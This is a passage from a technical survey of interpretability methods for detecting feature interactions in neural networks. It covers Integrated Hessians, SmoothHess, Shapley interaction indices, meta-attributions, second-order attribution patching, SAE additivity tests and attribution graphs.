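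Janizek and colleagues read $\Gamma_{ij}$ in two ways, as the joint effect of a pair and as an explanation of one feature's importance in terms of another. The second reading gives a reasonable defence of the self-terms. Under it, the self-term of 1/4 is correct, because the share of $a$ in $ab$ does grow when $a$ grows. But they also describe the self-term as the feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions, which is misleading for $ab$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that the right method depends on the goal. To find ANDs, we need to know what each feature does alone, which the self-term doesn't measure.

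The leakage matters less for ranking pairs than for measuring them. If a function has the form $\alpha a + \beta b + \Delta\,ab$, the pair term is exactly $\Delta/4$, so ranking pairs by this term gives the same order as ranking them by $\Delta$. The ranking becomes unreliable when some interactions are products and others are gates, or when higher-order interactions add to the pair terms.

The baseline also affects what counts as a conjunction. If the baseline is (0,1), where $b$ is already on, moving to (1,1) changes only $a$, so $a$ gets the whole output of $ab$ as a main effect. When there is no natural baseline, Janizek and colleagues average over many baselines drawn from the training data, a version they call Expected Hessians. If $b$ is on in half of those baselines, the average will mix the two results.

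### Smoothing a ReLU network

A ReLU network has a zero Hessian almost everywhere, so the double integral gives zero for every pair. Applying integrated gradients twice has the same problem in practice. Software estimates $\phi_i$ from gradients at a fixed number of points, so the second application differentiates those gradients. Each one stays constant under a small change in the input, so the derivative of their sum is zero.

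Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, without retraining the network:

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the sharpness of the bend, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the integral. A smaller $\beta$ spreads the bend over a wider range, which makes the integral easier to estimate but moves the function further from ReLU. For a single SoftPlus unit with $d$ inputs, they prove that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at most on the order of $d\beta^2/\varepsilon$ interpolation points, so doubling $\beta$ quadruples the bound. In practice, they found that fewer than 300 points, and often about 50, were enough to approximately satisfy completeness.

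The smoothing has very different effects on the integrated and ordinary Hessians. The table shows both for the gate $s_\beta(a+b-1.2)$ at (1,1). (The values are calculated from the formulas.)

| sharpness $\beta$ | mixed derivative at (1,1) | pair term of Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.15 |

As the smoothed gate approaches the real one, the integrated value converges, while the mixed derivative at the input vanishes. The integrated value converges because the line crosses the kink. If the line runs along a kink, the value has no limit. For example, the function $|a-b|$, which a network can build from two ReLU units, computes XOR exactly at the four corners. Its kink lies along the diagonal, which is also the line of integration. With SoftPlus, each pair term is $-\beta/8$, or −1.25 for $\beta = 10$ and −12.5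 for $\beta = 100$, so the apparent strength of the interaction depends entirely on the choice of $\beta$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note the same difficulty for integrated gradients, which are undefined for $\max(a,b)$ on this line.

Torop and colleagues object to SoftPlus because it smooths every neuron inside the network separately, which can give uneven weight to what lies on different sides of the input. Their method, SmoothHess, leaves the network alone and averages its output over random Gaussian perturbations $\delta$ of the input. The averaged function is smooth, and its Hessian needs only ordinary gradients:

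$$H = \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\Sigma^{-1}\,\delta\;\nabla f(x+\delta)^T\right]$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the perturbations. The calculation draws a perturbation, computes the gradient at the perturbed input, multiplies each entry of the perturbation by each entry of the gradient, and averages over many draws. If the gradient with respect to $b$ tends to be larger when $a$ has moved up, the two interact. Because the method compares gradients from different places, it detects kinks that lie between them.

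Torop and colleagues compared the two kinds of smoothing on a test function with a known answer. They trained a six-layer ReLU network to memorise a function of two inputs whose mixed derivative is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin, an average of 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at the origin for nearly every smoothing width they tried. The exceptions were very small widths, where it picked up noise in the fitted network. The SoftPlus version gave 2.5 only over a short range of $\beta$, somewhere between 100 and about 3,000.

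An average of 2.5 correctly summarises the neighbourhood, but it describes none of the four quadrants, one of which has a strong interaction of the opposite sign. The width sets the size of the neighbourhood. For the ReLU gate at (1,1), the Gaussian formula gives a mixed derivative of almost zero when the standard deviation on each feature is 0.1, 0.30 when it is 0.5, and 0.14 when it is 2. The maximum occurs when the typical change in $a+b$ equals the distance to the kink, so one width can't suit gates with different distances. Reporting results for several widths would at least show which interactions depend on the choice.

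### Tests with known and unknown answers

The XOR network from earlier gives the simplest demonstration. Janizek and colleagues compared its outputs at (0,0) and (1,1), which are both near zero. Integrated gradients gave the two inputs the same attributions. Integrated Hessians gave a negative interaction at (1,1), where the ordinary Hessian is zero. For the formula $a + b - 2ab$, the self-terms at (1,1) are each 0.5 and the pair terms are each −0.5, so the table shows two positive effects cancelled by a negative interaction. The individual effects are 1 each, but the method's self-terms include only half of each.

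For a larger test, they generated data with ten normally distributed features and a label that was the sum of interactions between 20 of the 45 possible pairs. A three-layer network learned the label with a correlation above 0.99. They then used a benchmark called Remove and Retrain, which removes the interactions a method ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how quickly its error rises. A faster rise means the method ranked the important interactions first.

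They ran this test with five kinds of interaction, including products and $\min(x_i, x_j)$, a common continuous version of AND. In the text, they claim that Integrated Hessians did best on all five, but in the caption of the main plot they make an exception for an estimate of the Shapley interaction index, which takes much more computation. Either way, Integrated Hessians clearly ranked pairs better than the Hessian at the input did. The test favours pairwise methods in general, since the data contained no interactions among three or more features.

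Their language example is the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer that they fine-tuned on movie reviews, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". These interactions are a plausible reason for the different predictions. The transformer was also more accurate overall, at 91% compared with 82%.

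However, a positive interaction in this model can mean several things. Janizek and colleagues also found positive interactions between negative adjectives describing the same noun. They attribute these to saturation, since a second negative adjective adds little once the first has made the review negative. This is OR-like behaviour for the negative class, and the interaction is positive only because the output measures positivity. "Not bad" and a pair of negative adjectives can therefore have interactions of the same sign, and we can distinguish them only by the effects of the individual words.

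### Switching features on and off

Shapley methods switch features between their baseline and input values instead of taking derivatives. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is switched on, averaged over all orders of switching on the features. For $ab$, each feature gets 1/2, as with integrated gradients.

The versions for pairs average mixed differences. The Shapley–Taylor index, for example, gives the pair $i,j$

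$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of the other $n-2$ features, and $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ is the mixed difference of $i$ and $j$ while the features in $T$ are on and the rest are off. A single feature gets only the change it causes when everything else is off. For $ab$, this puts the whole value of 1 on the pair and nothing on either feature. It also gives "red but not square" its −1.

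With three features, each pair in $abc$ gets 1/3. This is better than assigning part of the interaction to single features, but it still describes one three-way AND as three pairwise interactions. The older Shapley interaction index, which Janizek and colleagues used in their comparison, doesn't satisfy completeness, so its values may not add up to the change in output.

The main disadvantage of Shapley interaction values is the computation they require, since the number of on–off combinations doubles with every added feature. Janizek and colleagues compared running times on a small network with 5, 50 and 500 inputs. Integrated Hessians were slower than the alternatives for few inputs but faster for many. Even a rough Shapley estimate from 200 random samples would have taken about 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs.

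The results of both approaches also depend on which output they measure. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) considers a noisy AND in which the probability of "on" is a sigmoid of $\beta(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$. With $\beta = 10$, the probability is 0.99 when both inputs are on and below 0.01 otherwise, so its mixed difference is 0.98. The logit, which is the sigmoid's input, is a sum of the two inputs' separate effects, so its mixed difference is exactly zero. The same choice of output arises for an SAE latent, because its ReLU gate applies a threshold to a sum and the AND appears only after the threshold.

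The two members of a pair may work together in some contexts and duplicate each other in others, which a single signed score can hide. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore measures synergy and redundancy separately. It covers all 325 pairs of 26 attention heads in a circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Some families of heads were mainly synergistic with the heads that suppress the repeated name, by 0.43 on average, while others were mainly redundant with them, by 0.88.

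### Repeating the attribution

Integrated gradients can be applied three times as well as twice. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, treat attribution as an operator $A_i$ that turns a function $f$ into another function, feature $i$'s share of $f$. Integrated Hessians are $A_iA_jf$, and the third-order attributions are $A_iA_jA_kf$. Summing the third-order attributions over one index gives the second-order ones.

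They tested this on data from the function

$$3x_1x_2x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_5x_6 + x_6x_7x_8$$

with a little noise, fitting a smooth statistical model to 500 examples. The second-order attributions matched the pairs in the formula, and the third-order ones recovered its two three-way products. The only real data was a set of about 400 house prices in Taipei. For three randomly chosen houses, the attributions to single features differed, but the graphs of interactions were similar. Distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude seemed to act jointly. That model was quadratic by design, and nobody knows the true interactions, so this is an illustration more than a test.

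Butler and colleagues don't discuss the leakage, but their operators give a way to reduce it. Each application of $A_a$ to $ab$ halves it, so the term for $a$ alone is 1/2 at first order, 1/4 at second and 1/8 at third. A true main effect such as $3a$ stays the same however often the operator acts. Repetition therefore gradually separates what $a$ does alone from what it does with others. The price is a table with $n^3$ entries at third order, and three-way products leak as well. For $abc$, only 6 of the 27 equal entries involve all three features. (These fractions follow from the definition.)

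### Meta-attributions

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, remove the leakage more directly. They trace it to the second step of the recursive methods, which varies feature $i$ again along with all the others. They instead keep $i$ at its input value and measure how its attribution changes as the other features switch on. The attribution of $i$ with all other features off is its individual effect, and a Shapley calculation divides the rest of its attribution among the other features.

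The table compares the methods on $a + ab^2$ at (1,1), where $a$ contributes 1 alone, $b$ contributes nothing alone, and the two together add another 1. (The values come from the formulas that Baniecki and colleagues give for this function.)

| method | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | effect of $b$ on the share of $a$ | effect of $a$ on the share of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
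| Shapley–Taylor, pair value split equally | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| meta-attribution of integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Integrated Hessians assign $b$ 0.44 for an effect it doesn't have. The last two rows give the same individual effects and the same total for the pair, and differ only in how they divide that total between the two directions. The unequal split comes from the exponent of $b$, which makes no difference when features are either on or off. The direction, which Baniecki and colleagues present as an advantage, therefore reflects the attribution method at least as much as the network.

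The approach works with any first-order method, including some designed for transformers. Baniecki and colleagues applied it to the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They used AttnLRP, which passes an output's score backwards through the layers to the input tokens, and averaged over answers of up to 100 tokens. For a prompt of $d$ tokens, they estimated the Shapley values from $32(d-1)$ combinations per target token, because trying every combination was impossible.

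Baniecki and colleagues wrote 21 prompts and marked two to four interacting token pairs in each, including "not bad", "false positive" and "honey butter" in a question about a vegan recipe. They then measured how many of these pairs appeared among the strongest interactions, up to the top 15%. Model size made no significant difference, but pretrained and instruction-tuned models differed, which they attributed to the pretrained models failing to understand some prompts.

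In individual examples, the strong interactions included "honey" with "butter", "chest" with "CT", and "class" with "ify", which are two pieces of one word. The presence of "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", while removing "pulmonary" would have raised the attribution of "embolism". These pairs are sensible, but the labels reflect what people expect from the language, not what the models compute. Baniecki and colleagues call this part of their work illustrative and say a rigorous comparison would need tests that insert or delete pairs of tokens.

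The results for meta-attributions are stronger in models that match images with text. One test checks whether an explanation links object names to the right regions of an image. In CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, attention-based attribution scored 0.77 with one named object and 0.25 with four, which is no better than guessing. Meta-attributions scored 0.84 with one object and 0.90 with four. An existing second-order method scored 0.76 and 0.79 and took far longer to run.

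### From words to latents

Nearly all of these language experiments treat words or tokens as the inputs and the model's final prediction as the output. An interaction between "not" and "bad" shows that the two words act jointly somewhere in the network, but not in which layer, or whether an attention head or an MLP combines them. The negation circuit in the bilinear model was more informative because its inputs and outputs were SAE latents on either side of one MLP.

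Text is also an inconvenient input for derivatives. Each token is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the Hessian over a whole text is enormous. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, avoid computing the full Hessian by multiplying it with random vectors, and reduce the results to one score per token. Their formula applies each random vector to a single token's numbers and uses only the part of the product for that same token, so the score measures curvature within one token's vector and leaves out every interaction between tokens.

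With SAE latents, each feature is one number and only about 32 are active on a token. Zero is also a more natural baseline, because a latent is zero when its feature is absent. The earlier formula for an MLP's mixed derivatives applies at every point on the line, and its matrices $A$ and $B$ stay the same if the set of latents is fixed. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, 50 points would take about 4 billion multiplications per token. This is practical for a sample of text, though probably not for training.

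Integration would also correct the worst failure of the Hessian at a single input. For the GELU unit with input $4a + 4b - 4.8$, whose mixed derivative at (1,1) has the wrong sign, the pair term under Integrated Hessians is about 0.64, which has the right one. (This value comes from evaluating the integral numerically.)

Integrated Hessians scales all 32 latents down to zero together and gives the most weight to the point where each is at 37% of its usual strength, but the model never produces activations like that. SmoothHess has a similar problem, because its Gaussian noise can push latents below zero. Switching whole latents on and off keeps each one at a value it can have, but exact Shapley values for 32 latents would need about 4 billion combinations. Mixed differences with the rest of the token held fixed need only 529 passes through the MLP, although they measure each pair in just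 one context.

Like the Jacobian and Hessian, these methods can also miss inhibition. Integrated Hessians and the Shapley indices both assign zero to a feature whose input value equals its baseline. With a zero baseline, they therefore assign zero to "square" when it is absent, even though its absence allows a "red but not square" latent to stay active.

The table also needs to include the SAE's reconstruction error, since completeness otherwise accounts only for the reconstructed part of the activation. Treating the error as an extra variable, with a strength of 1 at the actual input and 0 at the baseline, would give it a self-term and a pair term with every latent. Large pair terms with the error would suggest that the MLP combines the latents with something the dictionary has missed.

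## Second-order effects in language-model circuits

Researchers studying circuits in language models usually measure one component at a time, such as an attention head, a neuron or an SAE latent. Second derivatives can improve the estimate of what one component does or show that two components act jointly. These two uses rely on different parts of the Hessian, so a method that computes only the part needed for the single-component estimate may reveal nothing about joint effects.

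### Patching and its linear approximation

Activation patching measures how much a component contributes to a behaviour. Researchers run the model on two matched texts, then repeat one run with a single component's activation copied from the other run. In indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test case, one text might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and the other might replace the second "John" with "Alice". Researchers then record how patching changes the model's score for "Mary".

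Every component needs its own run. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but an SAE for one of its layers can have 24,576 latents. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a gradient. If $M(a)$ is the model's score as a function of a component's activation $a$, and patching changes that activation by $\delta$, then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \;\approx\; \nabla M \cdot \delta$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly along the line from $a$ to $a+\delta$.

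Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \;\approx\; \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the score with respect to that component's activation. They never compute $H$ itself. They compute the gradient, multiply it by $\delta$ to get a single number, and differentiate that number. The result is the vector $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product, and its dot product with $\delta$ gives the term they need. On GPT-2 small this takes 1.1 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.4 for attribution patching.

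The remaining error can grow with the cube of the change, so a large $\delta$ can make the correction overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also split $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and correction at each one. Their bound on the error then falls in proportion to $1/K^2$.

The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients here changes one head at a time.

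| model and task | attribution patching | one-step correction | five-step correction | integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia, 410 million, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

The one-step correction overshot on Pythia, as the theory predicts, and more than doubled the error. Curvature is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors that remain after five steps. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but its error on Pythia was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. On the Gemma task, both multi-step methods level off at about 41% error. These errors may arise because the patched runs and the gradients measure slightly different effects, but the paper doesn't settle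 this.

### Diagnosing a bad estimate

To find unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^T H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}$$

A value of $\tilde{R}$ near 1 means that the correction is about as large as the original estimate. One head in GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names, has a true effect of 0.765 on the IOI task, but attribution patching gives an estimate of 0.174. This underestimate drops the head from 7th to 27th place among the 144 heads. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the head to 12th place, so $\tilde{R}$ is 1.32.

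The diagnostic is less dependable across many components. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. To save time, Zhang and Wang recommend computing $\tilde{R}$ for every component and correcting only the flagged ones. This saves time only if the flagged components get the slower multi-step correction, because $\tilde{R}$ already contains the second-order term and the one-step correction therefore needs no extra computation.

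Zhang and Wang also conclude that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, and not from the component's own nonlinearity. Their evidence for this is weak in the case of MLP neurons. For a neuron with input $z$ and output $f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial f}\,f''(z) + \frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial f^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own curvature and the second from later layers. Zhang and Wang compare the left-hand side with $f''(z)$ alone, and find that the two differ by a factor of 2 to 66 and are almost uncorrelated. This comparison leaves out $\partial M/\partial f$, the neuron's effect on the score, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. The two would therefore differ even if later layers were linear.

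Their other results suggest that a neuron's own curvature can add a lot of error to attribution patching. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4% when they patched them after it. The only additional step in the first case is the neuron's own GELU. The median was also 4% for attention heads. These results fit the earlier account of MLPs, in which features interact at the activation function.

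### Correcting one feature is not measuring a pair

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on SAE latents at two layers of GPT-2 small, using 50 IOI prompts and about 2,500 latents per layer with a measurable effect.

| | layer 5 | layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| mean error of attribution patching | 0.000048 | 0.000669 |
| mean error after correction | 0.000009 | 0.000097 |
| reduction | 81.5% | 85.5% |
| correlation with true effects before correction | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

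The reductions are large, but the original error was very small. The uncorrected estimates already had a correlation of 0.9996, so a linear fit to them leaves less than 0.1% of the variance unexplained. Correlations depend mostly on the largest effects, so the estimates of some small effects may still be far off in relative terms. The gradient alone was still enough to rank the important latents in this model.

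This result might suggest that feature effects simply add up, but it only covers changes to one latent at a time. If latents $i$ and $j$ change the activation by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, the second-order estimate of their joint effect is

$$\nabla M\cdot(\delta_i + \delta_j) + \tfrac12\,\delta_i^T H\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\,\delta_j^T H\,\delta_j + \delta_i^T H\,\delta_j$$

The second and third terms are the single-latent corrections. The last term is the interaction, which approximates the mixed difference between the two latents. For $M = ab$ at (1,1), both single-latent estimates are exact, so both corrections are zero. The two estimates add up to a drop of 2, but removing both latents lowers the score by only 1, and the interaction term accounts for the whole difference.

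Zhang and Wang acknowledge omitting these terms and say that measuring them for $n$ components would take on the order of $n^2$ Hessian-vector products. For SAE latents at one place in the model, $n$ products are enough, because once $H\delta_i$ is known, its dot product with each other $\delta_j$ gives the interaction between latents $i$ and $j$. A token with 32 active latents would need 32 products to cover all 496 pairs.

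The paper's appendix also describes a fast version that computes one product for all components together and reads off each component's part. By the same algebra, each part would include half of that component's interactions with all the others. In the $ab$ example, the estimate for removing $a$ would change from the correct −1 to −0.5. The paper doesn't explain how the fast version avoids this.

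### Removing features in groups

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures joint effects without derivatives. For each prompt, the researchers select the 16 most active latents at one token and remove random subsets of their contributions to the activation, keeping each latent with probability 1/2. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. They then run the rest of the model as usual and record a score, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

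Let $g(S)$ be the score when the latents in $S$ remain. The SAE additivity residual of order $r$ is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(g(S))}$$

where $a$ can be any sum of terms that each involve at most $r$ latents. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is the score described earlier, which allows only single effects, and $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is what remains after adding a term for every pair. The difference between them has a simple form:

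$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 - \mathrm{SAR}_2 = \frac{1}{16\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}\sum_{i<j}\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{ij}]\big)^2$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the mixed difference of latents $i$ and $j$, and the expectation is over random choices of the other latents. An interaction that changes sign between contexts can average to zero, and then it counts towards $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ instead.

The researchers measured 384 subsets per prompt, fitted the sums to 256 of them and tested the fit on the other 128. The main experiments cover six behaviours in each of three models, for a total of 18 settings. The table gives the median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ over 1,000 prompts, in percent.

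| behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying a name | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| subject–verb agreement | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| choosing a pronoun | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| recalling a fact | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| indirect object identification | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| comparing numbers | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Single effects thus explain 92 to 98% of the variance. This leaves room for some strong conjunctions, even though it sounds close to additive. Suppose some of the 16 latents form AND pairs, which add 1 only when both latents are active, while each of the other latents adds 1 on its own. The definition of $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ then gives 1.7% for one AND pair, 3.7% for two, 6.1% for three and 9.1% for four. The measured scores are therefore compatible with anywhere from two to almost eight of the 16 latents acting only through ANDs. They are equally compatible with many weak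 interactions and no AND at all.

Some of the interaction may also come from normalisation. It rescales the whole activation, so removing one latent changes the effect of all the others, even unrelated ones. The published scores don't separate this effect from interactions that an MLP computes.

The measure also depends heavily on the layer. The 18 settings use fairly late layers, 21 to 24. At layers 8 and 9, it ranged from 11% to 32% for the behaviours tested there. It fell from the earliest layer to the latest in eight of nine comparisons. Later layers leave less computation in which features can interact, and the researchers found a similar decline when they replaced the latents with random mixtures of them.

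### Are SAE latents special?

Those random mixtures serve as a baseline. The researchers rotate the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that span the same directions and add up to the same total. They then remove random subsets of the new contributions. In all 18 settings, the median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ was lower for the SAE latents than for the mixtures. The difference was large for subject–verb agreement in Mistral, at 2.2% compared with 12.0%, and tiny for number comparison in the same model, at 6.5% compared with 6.6%. (This test used 100 prompts per setting, so its figures differ slightly from those in the table.)

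If the score were a quadratic function of the activation, this comparison would measure how close the Hessian is to diagonal. Expanding the quadratic shows that these rotations preserve both the variance that single effects explain and the sum of the squared Hessian entries, so they can only shift that sum between diagonal and off-diagonal entries. A lower $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ would then mean that less of the curvature lies between different latents.

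Random mixtures are a weak baseline, however, because a few latents are often much more active than the others. If one contribution is ten times the size of the rest, its diagonal entry will probably dominate the Hessian whatever the latent means, and a rotation will spread that entry over many pairs. Testing an untrained dictionary with similarly unequal contributions would show how much of the advantage comes from what the SAE has learned.

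Adding pairwise terms improved the predictions in every setting. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured scores rose from 0.978 to 0.996. When the researchers used the fitted sum to choose the best of the 128 test subsets, the average gap between the chosen subset's score and the best score fell from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range of scores. Replacing the 120 pairwise terms with 120 random three-way terms worked less well in all 18 settings, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. In most settings, pairs accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of what single effects missed. The true shares are probably higher, because the pairwise model fits 137 coefficients to only 256 measurements and some of its test error is fitting error.

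Effects were much less additive in a steering experiment that added features to the activations instead of removing them. The experiment used 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions for 1,024 combinations of them. Single effects alone left 64% of the variance unexplained. Adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Results varied by subject, with a large gain in chemistry and a loss in law. Measuring accuracy also creates interactions of its own, because an answer counts only when its logit exceeds all the others.

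The size of the change helps reconcile these results with the near-perfect gradients in GPT-2 small. For small changes, single effects shrink in proportion to the change, while pairwise effects shrink with its square. Halving the removed contributions lowered $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ in eight of nine settings. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of features. Removing eight latents together involves 28 pairwise terms, none of which affects a test that removes one latent at a time. Feature effects therefore look almost linear when tested one at a time and mostly additive in groups at late layers, but an additive model can be badly wrong for large changes spread over many layers.

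### Removing and restoring edges

Finding an interaction doesn't show whether it is an AND or an OR. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two with the tests described earlier, removing an edge's signal (noising) and restoring it (denoising). They search the whole model for a circuit twice, once with each test. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising search, OR if it appears only in the denoising search, and additive if it appears in both.

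Attribution patching can run both tests, but it misses some edges because their gradients are zero. At (1,1), the OR-like function $\min(1,\ a+b)$ has a gradient of zero, so the removal test misses both inputs. At (0,0), $ab$ has a gradient of zero, so the restoration test misses both inputs of an AND. More accurate estimates wouldn't help, because changing either input alone has no effect in either case. A greedy search, which tests edges one after another and discards those that seem unimportant, does slightly better. It discards whichever input of an OR it tests first, then keeps the other, which has become essential.

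Chen and colleagues checked their labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive edges did clearly more. Removing one OR edge did little damage. The two-edge removals are the most informative part of this check because the labels come from tests of single edges. However, they measured damage with the KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the logits, so two equal additive effects produce about four times the divergence of one. A mixed difference calculated from these divergences would be positive or negative for reasons unrelated to the circuit, so logits would be a better scale.

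In the labelled circuits for the IOI task, AND gates usually received edges from components with different functions, while OR gates received edges almost exclusively from components with the same function, which could act as backups for one another. This is consistent with AND gates combining different kinds of information, but the evidence comes from one well-studied task in a small model.

The method can't show how common ANDs are. Chen and colleagues give both searches about the same number of edges, because additive edges would be mislabelled if one search returned a larger circuit. But when the two circuits are about the same size, each must have about the same number of edges that the other lacks, so the counts of AND and OR edges are nearly equal by construction. The share of additive edges also depended heavily on the search method.

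### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Another approach rebuilds the model's computation so that edges are exactly linear. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) did this for GPT-2 small by inserting SAEs and transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

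They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and add a fixed error term wherever its output differs from the original. For the prompt they are studying, they also freeze the attention weights and the denominators in the normalisation steps. With all of these fixed, a latent's input before its threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

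where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the input to $t$ with respect to $a_s$ through the frozen model.

The mixed derivatives of that input are zero by construction. An AND can still arise at the threshold, as it can with TopK. If a latent activates only when its input is at least 1.2, edges of 0.9 and 0.7 must both be present to activate it, but with edges of 1.5 and 1.3, either one is enough. The graph shows both cases as two positive edges into an active latent, so a reader needs to know the threshold to tell them apart.

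Freezing hides other interactions completely. If a model computes $ab$ and we hold $b$ at its observed value, the graph has an edge from $a$, and $b$ appears only as part of that edge's weight. Attention involves such a product, because a head multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs account for the information moved between tokens, but not for why the model moved it. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph, and they suspect this is because it mainly affects where the model attends.

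Because it includes error terms, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly on the original prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which can fail further from that prompt. They tested this by changing activations in both the frozen replacement and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. The changes diverged much more in size than in direction, which Ameisen and colleagues attribute to the frozen normalisation. For individual pairs of latents, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier latent.

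Without the error terms and the freezing, the replacement is much less accurate. In the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases. Its derivatives may be less accurate still, since transcoders are trained to match the MLP's outputs, not its derivatives. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similarity of only 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and an MLP, although they measured a transcoder for a single layer. An edge in an attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and testing whether two edges form an AND requires removing each latent alone and then both together.

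## Attention, binding and the limits of derivatives within one token

Two features can interact strongly without that interaction having anything to do with binding. Take the two scenes again, one with a red square and a blue circle, the other with a red circle and a blue square. If a network adds the directions of all four features into one activation vector, both scenes give

$$\phi_{\text{red}} + \phi_{\text{square}} + \phi_{\text{blue}} + \phi_{\text{circle}}$$

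Anything the network computes from this vector alone must be the same for both scenes, and so must the Jacobian, the Hessian and every mixed difference. No method could recover pairings that the vector doesn't contain, so this limit isn't specific to derivatives.

### Combining features before adding them up

A network can avoid the problem by forming conjunctions while the objects are still represented at separate tokens. In "a red square and a blue circle", an attention head can copy "red" onto the token "square", and the MLP there can compute "red and square". That token has only one colour and one shape, so the AND concerns a single object. The network can then add "red and square" to "blue and circle" without confusing the scene with one containing a blue square and a red circle. JSAEs and Hessians across an MLP suit this case if researchers apply them at the token where the conjunction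 forms.

Tags are the alternative, but the way a network attaches them matters. Suppose it adds a vector $t_1$ to both features of the red object and $t_2$ to both features of the blue one. The sum is the same for both scenes:

$$\phi_{\text{red}} + \phi_{\text{square}} + \phi_{\text{blue}} + \phi_{\text{circle}} + 2t_1 + 2t_2$$

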